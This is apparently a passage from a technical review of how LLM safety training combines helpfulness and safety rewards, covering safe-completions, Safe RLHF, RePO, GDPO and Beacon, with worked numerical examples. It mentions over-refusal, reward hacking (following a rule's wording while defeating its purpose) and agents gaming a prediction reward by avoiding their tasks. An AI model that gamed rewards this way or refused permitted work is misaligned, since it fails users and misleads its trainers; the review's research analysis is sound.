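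GPT-5 declined to give specifications in response to the engineering question. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the safety policy for the prompt's category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing. It answers directly, gives high-level guidance without operational detail, or politely refuses and offers alternatives. A judge model given the same policy filters out unsafe answers. The model being trained learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt alone.

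The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the safety policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, low-severity violations. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The judges read only the prompt and the final answer.

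Counting indirect help makes the product of the helpfulness and safety scores less vulnerable to mistakes by the safety judge. Suppose a bare refusal of a bomb-making request scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while full instructions score 1 for helpfulness. If the safety judge mistakenly gives the instructions 0.15 instead of 0, their reward is 0.15, which is higher than the refusal's 0.1. If a refusal with useful alternatives can score 0.7 for helpfulness, the judge would have to rate the instructions above 0.7 for safety to give them the higher reward.

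Grading safety by severity also helps when every answer in a group violates the policy. Multiplying helpfulness by a 0-or-1 safety score would give every answer a reward of zero, so GRPO would learn nothing from the group. Severity grades let the update favour the milder violations. Adding helpfulness to a 0-or-1 safety score would be worse, because it would reinforce the most helpful of the unsafe answers.

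A drawback of the severity grades is that they allow helpfulness to offset a violation. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but the formula doesn't enforce this. The borderline answer in the fireworks example breaks the policy and still gets a higher reward than the compliant partial answer. How often this happens depends on how harshly the judge scores borderline cases, and the description of the method gives no examples of such scores.

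OpenAI also changed the policy that the safety judge applies. The old policy on illicit behaviour was based on whether the user requested advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. For example, the model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but it should still refuse anyone who states a clear intent to cause harm.

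Anthropic may have arrived at something similar in a different way. According to Yuan and colleagues, the documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, without an explicit formula for combining the two.

### Did safe-completions work?

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For the controlled pair, they trained two models similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one with safe-completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

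In the human evaluation, three to five reviewers compared each pair of models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. Each model's helpfulness figure is the share of comparisons it won, with ties left out of both models' figures.

| Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
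| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness was much larger than the gain in safety. Reviewers also chose safe-completion answers more often when asked which answer better balanced the two.

An automated evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, with four answers from each model. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

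The automated helpfulness ratings favour safe-completions almost by design. The grader rated safe answers from 1 to 4, with 1 for a hard refusal, 2 for general safety advice and 3 for a partial answer or concrete alternatives. A model that learns to add advice and alternatives to its refusals will gain a point or two on this scale, whether or not users want them. On malicious prompts, the controlled safe-completion model gained more than a point. The human comparisons are better evidence because the reviewers judged helpfulness for themselves.

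Yuan and colleagues also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, so it produced fewer dangerous answers in total.

In the controlled pair, a smaller share of unsafe answers were severe for the safe-completion model than for the refusal model, but that share would also fall if the model had just as many severe failures and many more mild ones. The safe-completion model did have slightly more failures on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Still, the human ratings mostly rule out the possibility that the share fell only because mild failures increased. Counting all answers, reviewers rated 33% fewer as clearly unsafe for the safe-completion model than for the refusal model, and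 50% fewer for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3.

None of this shows that multiplying the scores works better than adding them or taking the minimum. The controlled experiment replaced OpenAI's entire refusal-training recipe with the safe-completion recipe, which included both new supervised examples and a new reward. The supervised examples alone teach the model to offer partial answers and alternatives, so they could account for much of the gain. To isolate the effect of multiplying, researchers would need to train several models from the same supervised starting point, each with a different formula for combining the scores.

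### What OpenAI said in 2026

OpenAI still uses the term "safe completions", though its 2026 documents contain little about the reward. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts a large part of the safety evaluation under the heading "Safe Completions". The main metric is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions broke the safety policy. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant had a similar metric called "not_unsafe". A bare refusal would pass either check, so a high safe completion rate does not mean the model's answers were helpful.

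The system card measures unnecessary refusals separately. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also more helpful on legitimate ones. Safe-completions are meant to achieve both. The sections on training and model safety give no reward formula, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same answer can be acceptable for one user and not for another. A single safety score for each prompt and answer can't reflect this difference unless the judge is also given information about the user.

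### Safety scores that follow a written policy

A company may also want to change what counts as safe without training a new judge. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model built for this purpose. The model takes written safety rules and the conversation as input, and outputs a probability that the response complies. A children's game company and a public prosecutor could use the same model with different rules.

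To train it, Jiang and colleagues used real conversations and varied the rules applied to them. Adding a rule that a response breaks changes its label from safe to unsafe. They also had language models write stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, to teach the model degrees of severity. Language models don't always write such rules as instructed, so they kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the stricter version caught nearly everything the lenient one did. In a manual check of 100 of these pairs, 85% were in the intended order of strictness.

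Calibration matters when the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, because the reward depends on the safety score's value and not just its rank. Suppose a borderline answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a 70% chance of being safe. If an overconfident judge gives it a safety score of 0.95 instead of 0.7, its reward rises from 0.63 to 0.86. If a judge outputs only safety scores close to 0 or 1, every reward is close to either zero or the full helpfulness score.

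On CoSApien, a benchmark of custom safety policies, the configurable model had an average calibration error of 0.076, compared with 0.156 to 0.249 for the other models. This error is the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often responses were safe. The configurable model also classified responses more accurately, with an F1 score of 94.6% compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of unsafe responses that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On DynaBench, another test of custom rules, its F1 lead was smaller, at 75.8% to 73.4%.

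The model doesn't rely entirely on the rules it is given. Under a strict policy, it flagged 84.3% of responses that broke a particular rule. Deleting that rule lowered the figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. Developers who want to allow something therefore need to permit it explicitly.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with the product of this safety score and a separate helpfulness score. The table shows results for one training method, REINFORCE++, in three of the five domains they report. The baseline used an ordinary Llama model as the safety judge.

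| Domain | Safety, Llama judge | Safety, configurable judge | Helpfulness, Llama judge | Helpfulness, configurable judge | Combined score, Llama judge | Combined score, configurable judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.916 | 0.766 | 3.80 | 4.75 | 3.48 | 3.60 |
| Language learning | 0.931 | 0.825 | 3.04 | 4.71 | 2.83 | 3.88 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.941 | 0.850 | 4.12 | 4.89 | 3.90 | 4.17 |

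In all five domains, the configurable judge produced a higher combined score than the Llama judge but lower safety. The combined score multiplies safety by helpfulness, as the training reward does, so it counts an unsafe answer as no worse than a useless one. If the safety figures are read as the share of safe answers, scoring each unsafe answer as −1 would put the Llama judge slightly ahead for the Arab publisher, by 3.39 to 3.37, but the configurable judge would still lead in the other four domains. A company that required 90% safety would reject all five policies trained under this method with the configurable judge.

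The results are clearer with the other training method, which samples 100 answers to each prompt and then trains the policy to match the differences in their combined rewards. With the configurable judge, safety was about the same or better, and helpfulness was higher in four of the five domains. Jiang and colleagues did not specifically test for reward hacking, and they note that a policy could learn to follow a rule's literal wording while defeating its purpose.

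### A limit on average harm

Developers can set a limit on harm instead of choosing how much weight to give helpfulness relative to safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method for this, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that assigns higher costs to more harmful answers.

The cost model needs a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference training can't provide. Annotators therefore marked each answer as harmful or harmless, as well as saying which of two answers was more harmful. If *y*₁ is the more harmful answer, the loss for the pair is

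$$L = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\ell_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\ell_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

where *C* is the cost and the label *ℓ* is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The term with both costs teaches the model to rank the answers. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average cost stay below a limit. To enforce the limit, the training program maximises

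$$R - \lambda C$$

where *R* is the helpfulness reward and *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of harm. This is a weighted sum, but the weight changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that handle images, gives the update as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, J_C$$

where *J_C* is a moving average of the cost relative to the limit and *α* sets the speed. With *α* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises *λ* to 1.22, and one 2 points under lowers it to 0.82. The program then divides the combined objective by 1 + *λ*, so a high price of harm doesn't make the updates themselves larger. At *λ* = 4, helpfulness has 20% of the weight and safety has 80%.

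Making the weight on the cost, *λ*, adjustable largely solves the scale problem. If a developer multiplied the helpfulness score by 10, the average cost would rise above the limit, and *λ* would increase until the cost fell back to the limit.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better results, but GPT-4 still judged the Safe RLHF model better overall. Dai and colleagues attribute this to Safe RLHF's changing weight, which relaxes the pressure on safety once the policy meets the limit.

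The comparison doesn't fully establish this. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of *λ* should have the same best policy. Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have closed the gap. But Safe RLHF found a good weight in one run, which is an advantage when each training run is expensive.

Another experiment in the same paper supports grading harm by degree. Harmlessness improved much less when the cost model was replaced with a classifier that learns only whether an answer is harmful. Over three rounds of the full method, which included collecting new attacks, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The starting model, Alpaca, had little safety training, so modern models would have much less room to improve.

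### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average safety cost allows very safe answers to make up for unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe.

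The mix of prompts therefore affects how much harm the limit allows. Nine answers to recipe requests with costs of −5 each and one set of bomb instructions with a cost of 40 have an average cost of −0.5. A developer who adds harmless prompts to the training set, perhaps to reduce over-refusal, could unintentionally loosen the safety limit.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost with max(*C*, 0). A safe answer then adds nothing to the average, which can reach zero only if no answer has a positive cost. In practice, RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers, then trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones and on helpfulness minus *λ* times cost for the unsafe ones. The penalty weight *λ* grows as long as unsafe answers appear and never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable.

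This change also removes a reward for excessive caution. Suppose a bare refusal has a helpfulness reward of 0 and a cost of −10, while a useful, safe answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of −2. With *λ* = 1, *R* − *λC* gives the refusal 10 and the useful answer 7. RePO gives them 0 and 5. OpenAI's safety score has a similar effect. It can't go above 1, so an answer that already complies gains nothing from being more cautious.

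Peng and colleagues tested the method on two small models. The table shows the cost model's average cost and share of safe answers, the share GPT-4 rated safe on a partly different set of prompts, and the change in the helpfulness reward.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
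| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost well below zero, which counts as safe, but almost a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO did better on both safety and helpfulness.

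The cost model's figures probably overstate the safety gains, because Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for this evaluation. RePO also did better when GPT-4 judged the responses, which is a more independent check. For Alpaca, the comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already published, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, which would be the best test of whether RePO avoids rewarding excessive caution.

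RePO doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe, because it can penalise an unsafe answer only if the policy samples it and the cost model scores it as unsafe. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero, but this fell to about 85% in the later rounds, when the data included newly collected attacks.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that replace the average. One requires the policy to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

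### Sums inside a product

Before safe-completions, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI built the reward from many small rules (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). A language model checked each answer against specific descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and the results went directly into the reinforcement learning reward. Developers could then change the desired behaviour by editing a rule instead of collecting new human preferences. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

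*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* follows this style and combines sums with products. Its policy can look up safety rules with a tool before answering. The reward is

$$R = P_h \, P_f \, (R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

where *R_s* rewards safety, *R_c* rewards compliance on sensitive but permissible prompts, and *P_r* subtracts 0.4 for each faulty tool request. *P_h* and *P_f* multiply the total to penalise invented rules and badly formatted output. If the model pretends to have looked up a rule, *P_h* is 0 and the whole reward disappears, however good the answer is.

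Safety is one term in the sum, so an unsafe answer can still receive a reward. On a sensitive prompt, an unsafe answer that complies receives twice the reward of a safe refusal, as long as the format is correct and the tool requests are valid. Multiplying compliance by a 0-or-1 safety score would have reduced the unsafe answer's reward to zero.

The results were good despite the flaw in the formula. Average safety for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, while over-refusal fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.3%. The model also learned from supervised examples and had access to the rules, so the reward formula wasn't the only cause of the improvement. The same family of safety classifiers, Qwen3-Guard, supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores. Unsafe answers to merely sensitive prompts may also have been too rare during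 training for the flaw to matter.

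## Normalising rewards before or after adding them

A training program that adds helpfulness and safety scores can normalise the sum within each group, as GRPO normally does. It can instead normalise each score separately and then add the results, which is called decoupled normalisation. The order can change which answer training reinforces.

Suppose four answers to a risky question have helpfulness scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and only the answers scoring 0 and 2 are safe.

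| Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage from the normalised sum | Normalised helpfulness | Normalised safety | Advantage from decoupled normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.39 | −1.34 | +1 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.28 | −0.45 | +1 | +0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.45 | −1 | −0.55 |
| 6 | 0 | +1.39 | +1.34 | −1 | +0.34 |

Normalising the sum makes the most helpful unsafe answer the clear winner, because helpfulness varies by six points and safety by only one. Decoupled normalisation gives the two rewards equal influence, so the more helpful of the two safe answers wins. But it doesn't put safety first, so the most helpful unsafe answer still gets a positive advantage and the less helpful safe answer gets a negative one.

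Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation reweights the rewards in every group. In this group the standard deviations are 2.24 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, so being safe is worth about 4.5 points of helpfulness. If the helpfulness scores were 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 instead, being safe would be worth only 0.45 points. The normalised sum would then favour both safe answers, with advantages of +0.63, +1.26, −1.26 and −0.63. Decoupled normalisation would still give the advantages in the table, including +0.34 for an unsafe answer, because it scales helpfulness to a standard deviation of 1 however small the differences are. Decoupling therefore helps safety when helpfulness scores vary more than safety scores, and hurts it when they vary less.

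### How GDPO works

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a complete training method based on decoupled normalisation, which they developed at NVIDIA. It calculates advantages in three steps:

1. Group-normalise each reward separately.
2. Multiply each normalised reward by its weight, if the developer has set one, and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation plus a small constant.

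Each normalised reward averages zero within its group, so the batch mean in the last step is also zero. The step therefore only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without this step.

Because the last division applies to the whole batch, some groups still have larger advantages than others. With two equally weighted rewards, the standard deviation of the sums in a group is

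$$\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two rewards in that group. For the risky question, *ρ* is −0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.46. In a group of cover letters that are all safe, only helpfulness varies, and the standard deviation is 1. GDPO would therefore push about twice as hard on the cover letters as on the question where helpfulness and safety conflict. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlated rewards, but when applied to GDPO it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by one factor, so this imbalance would remain.

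Small advantages are sometimes appropriate. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum barely varies, and normalising it turns noise into large advantages. For example, if helpfulness is 0, 0, 1 and 1.01 and safety is 1, 1, 0 and 0, the normalised sum gives the last answer +1.73 and the others −0.58. Under GDPO, the sums of the normalised rewards are all within about 0.01 of zero before the batch step.

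When the safety score is continuous, decoupled normalisation can make trivial differences in safety count as much as helpfulness. If a judge gives every cover letter a safety score between 0.98 and 0.99, for example, the policy may learn to write blander letters.

### Is it wrong to give equal sums equal advantages?

Liu and colleagues mainly object to normalising the sum because it gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Their simplest example has two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, using the sample standard deviation. If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages don't change. With GDPO, they become −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch step, so earning both rewards counts for twice as much as earning one.

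GDPO also gives more credit for a reward that few answers earn. Suppose one answer in a group of four earns only the safety reward, two earn only the format reward, and the last earns neither. Normalising the sum gives each of the first three answers +0.58, whereas GDPO gives the safe answer +0.73 and the two well-formatted ones +0.42. This helps early in safety training, when safe answers to difficult prompts are rare.

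Another of the paper's examples is mistaken. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every sum is 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. But the normalised rewards are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so they cancel for every answer. This always happens when two equally weighted rewards have the same sum for every answer in the group, since one falls by as much as the other rises. If helpfulness and safety are the only rewards and have equal weights, GDPO can't produce a learning signal from a group whose sums all tie. Unequal weights or a third reward could change that.

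The objection also applies to continuous scores. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that if the other answers in a group stay the same, normalising the sum makes an answer's advantage depend only on its total reward. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the scores are scaled. A developer who has chosen scales on which a point of safety is worth exactly a point of helpfulness would want equal totals to get equal advantages. But a reward model's scale is largely an arbitrary result of its training, so equal totals mean much less.

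### GDPO's own experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, the model earned a reward of 0 or 1 for the format of its output and another from −3 to 3 for how well its tool calls matched the correct ones. For maths, it earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows the tool-calling results, averaged over five runs, and accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition.

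| Model and test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool-calling accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME accuracy | 54.6% | 56.9% |

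GDPO outperformed GRPO in most comparisons, but the paper's claim that it did so consistently is an overstatement. Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO had higher accuracy in ten comparisons, GRPO in four, and they tied in one. GDPO kept to the length limit better in all 15. On coding tasks with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

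Simple programs could check every reward in these experiments. None of the tasks had a safety reward or a helpfulness score from a judge model, so the results don't show how GDPO would handle a conflict between the two.

### Why a weight may not set the priority

Developers who want to put safety first could give it a larger weight after normalisation. In the group of four answers to the risky question, any weight above 1.34 gives both safe answers a positive advantage and both unsafe answers a negative one. But the weight needed depends on the group. If only one answer in eight is safe, each unsafe answer has a normalised safety score of just −0.38. If one unsafe answer is much more helpful than the other seven answers, which are all equally helpful, it could still have a positive advantage at any weight below 7.

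Weights also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, but the share of AIME answers over the length limit hardly changed. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. The model learned to write short answers within about the first 100 steps, whatever the method, while accuracy initially fell. The influence of a fixed weight can change during training. On the same tool-calling task, *SAW* (2026) found that under GRPO with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing.

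Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable.

The equivalent for safety is to count helpfulness only in safe answers. In the four-answer example, the helpfulness scores become 0, 2, 0 and 0, and decoupled normalisation gives advantages of +0.42, +2.73, −1.58 and −1.58. As long as the safety score is 0 or 1 and helpfulness can't be negative, every unsafe answer has the lowest possible score on both rewards, so no unsafe answer in a mixed group can get a positive advantage, whatever the weights.

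### When normalisation cancels a weight

Normalising a single reward within a group cancels any weight already applied to it, so GDPO has to apply weights after normalisation. When GRPO normalises the sum of two rewards, a weight applied beforehand still has an effect if both rewards vary within the group, but if only one varies, its weight cancels.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. The agents also predicted what they would observe next and earned a small reward at each step when their predictions improved. The weight on this reward, *λ*, was usually 0.1.

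Early in training, all four runs in a group often failed. Their task rewards were then equal, so most of the remaining variation came from the prediction reward. If *s_i* is the prediction score for run *i*, the advantage is approximately

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the group's mean prediction score and $\sigma_s$ is its standard deviation. The weight disappears. For the approximation to hold, *λσ_s* must be much larger than both the constant in the denominator and the spread from a small penalty for invalid actions.

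Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. With each weight, the largest advantages in failed groups were about ±7 to ±9, and the final success rate was 0% or 1%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. The advantages could get this large because the program normalised over every step of the four runs, up to 200 values. The agents learned to predict perfectly but completed almost no tasks, since observations that never change are the easiest to predict.

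Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse and gave a success rate of 51.6%. The same normalisation without the prediction reward gave 52.6%, so the reward did not help. Leaving failed groups out of the update gave 39.6%. Most of these comparisons use one run of a small model, but all 11 runs that kept both the prediction reward and ordinary normalisation failed.

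Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and their model produced the correct format 0% of the time. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward varied by at most one point, while the correctness reward varied by up to six. Without the division, a small reward stays small even in groups where nothing else varies. This is desirable if the small reward is a minor preference, but not if the developer needs the model to learn it.

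In safety training, the equivalent of Wang's failed group is one where every answer is unsafe. A developer might give helpfulness a weight of 0.01 so that safety always dominates, but normalising the sum in such a group would cancel that weight and reinforce the most helpful answer at full strength.

### Independent tests of GDPO

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest independent comparison in *Two is better than one*, changing only the order of normalisation. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the sampled answers agreed, and the other measured the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote. When they normalised the sum, the confidence reward produced gradients 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. When they normalised each reward before adding them, the gradients were similar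 in size.

Ye and colleagues at Apple trained a model to caption images. Their rewards are closer to a helpfulness score because judge models assessed each caption's accuracy, completeness and writing. Chen and colleagues, who developed Beacon, included GDPO in their safety experiments with Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | Normalised sum | Decoupled normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joarder and colleagues: GSM8K accuracy at step 280 | – | 46.5% | 67.2% |
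| Ye and colleagues: caption accuracy and coverage (DCScore) | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Chen and colleagues: average safety error, lower is better | 19.6% | 15.5% | 16.1% |

In the captioning test, normalising the sum of the rewards made the model worse than before training. All three rewards ran from 0 to 1, so a large mismatch in their ranges can't explain this, though their spread within a group could still have differed. Ye and colleagues weighted the rewards equally in this test, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

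GDPO alone did not make training stable. Joarder and colleagues also added a penalty on the small share of tokens that contributed most to making the policy overconfident. Without this penalty, the GDPO model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

On safety, however, GDPO's average error was slightly higher than GRPO's, although the difference is small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues don't explain which rewards they normalised separately. If safety was the only reward that varied on harmful prompts, GDPO would have had no other varying reward to balance it against. GDPO also can't create a difference between responses when all their safety scores are equal.

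Wang's results are also evidence against GDPO. A version that normalised the prediction reward separately and then multiplied it by its weight avoided total collapse, but two runs had success rates of 27.9% and 32.1%, below their matched baselines. Normalising separately kept the reward's influence small, but that influence was still harmful.

Other critics object to how GDPO weights the rewards. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. With equal weights, the other four can easily outweigh it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences interfere with each other in the same update.

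### When every answer is equally safe or unsafe

When each answer has a 5% chance of being safe, 34% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe answers. When the chance is 1%, only 8% do, and a group would need 69 answers to have an even chance of including a safe one.

With only a 0-or-1 safety reward, a group of answers that are all unsafe provides no training signal for GRPO. Adding a helpfulness reward is worse, because training then favours the more helpful unsafe answers. The next table shows four unsafe answers to a bomb-making request, with the most detailed instructions last. The graded safety scores are higher for milder violations.

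| Helpfulness | Graded safety | Advantage: sum, with safety 0 | Advantage: product, with safety 0 | Advantage: product, with graded safety | Advantage: graded safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.34 | 0 | +0.33 | +1.34 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 0.1 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 0 | +1.34 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.34 |

The sum reinforces the most detailed instructions. No weight on safety can prevent this, because every answer has the same safety score. Decoupled normalisation gives the same advantages before its batch step, and GDPO's batch step makes the problem relatively larger. The standard deviation of this group's sums is 1, compared with 0.46 for the mixed group at the start, so the push towards dangerous detail is about twice as strong as the push in the mixed group. If a policy answers a prompt safely 5% of the time, two-thirds of its groups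 of eight would contain no safe answers.

The product gives the policy no signal if safety is scored only as 0 or 1. With graded scores, the product pushes the policy away from the worst answer, while graded safety alone favours the mildest violation. In both graded cases, the update still makes some unsafe answers more likely, because GRPO always gives some answers a positive advantage when the rewards differ.

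A group in which every answer is safe causes fewer problems. On a harmless prompt, helpfulness should decide which answer ranks highest. On a harmful prompt where every answer is a refusal, the effect depends on whether the judge rewards safe alternatives or only compliance.

### How Beacon recovers a safety signal

Chen and colleagues also found a problem with zero advantages that involves no helpfulness reward. On difficult harmful prompts, their GRPO models kept giving unsafe answers, and those answers became more varied. Their explanation is that once the advantages are zero, only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more answers, still affect the update. If every answer within reach is unsafe, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

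$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL} + \lambda_H}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and the two *λ* values are the weights on the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so *α* is 0.5. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. The policy explores more, but nothing directs it towards safety. Without an entropy bonus, *α* is 1 and the probabilities stay the same.

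Beacon's main remedy is to also raise the probability of a stored safe response, including its reasoning, for each harmful prompt during training. This works even when every sampled answer is unsafe, but the developer needs a suitable response for every harmful prompt.

Beacon also filters the sampled answers. It pairs the highest-advantage answer with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, then keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps. In a group of eight, this removes the two middle-ranked answers.

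The reward depends on whether the prompt is harmful. On harmful prompts, only safety counts, so a more detailed unsafe answer gains nothing from being helpful. On harmless prompts, the reward is

$$R = \min\left(r_s, \frac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right)$$

where *r_s*, *r_u* and *r_o* are a reward model's scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. Badly formatted answers get zero on either kind of prompt.

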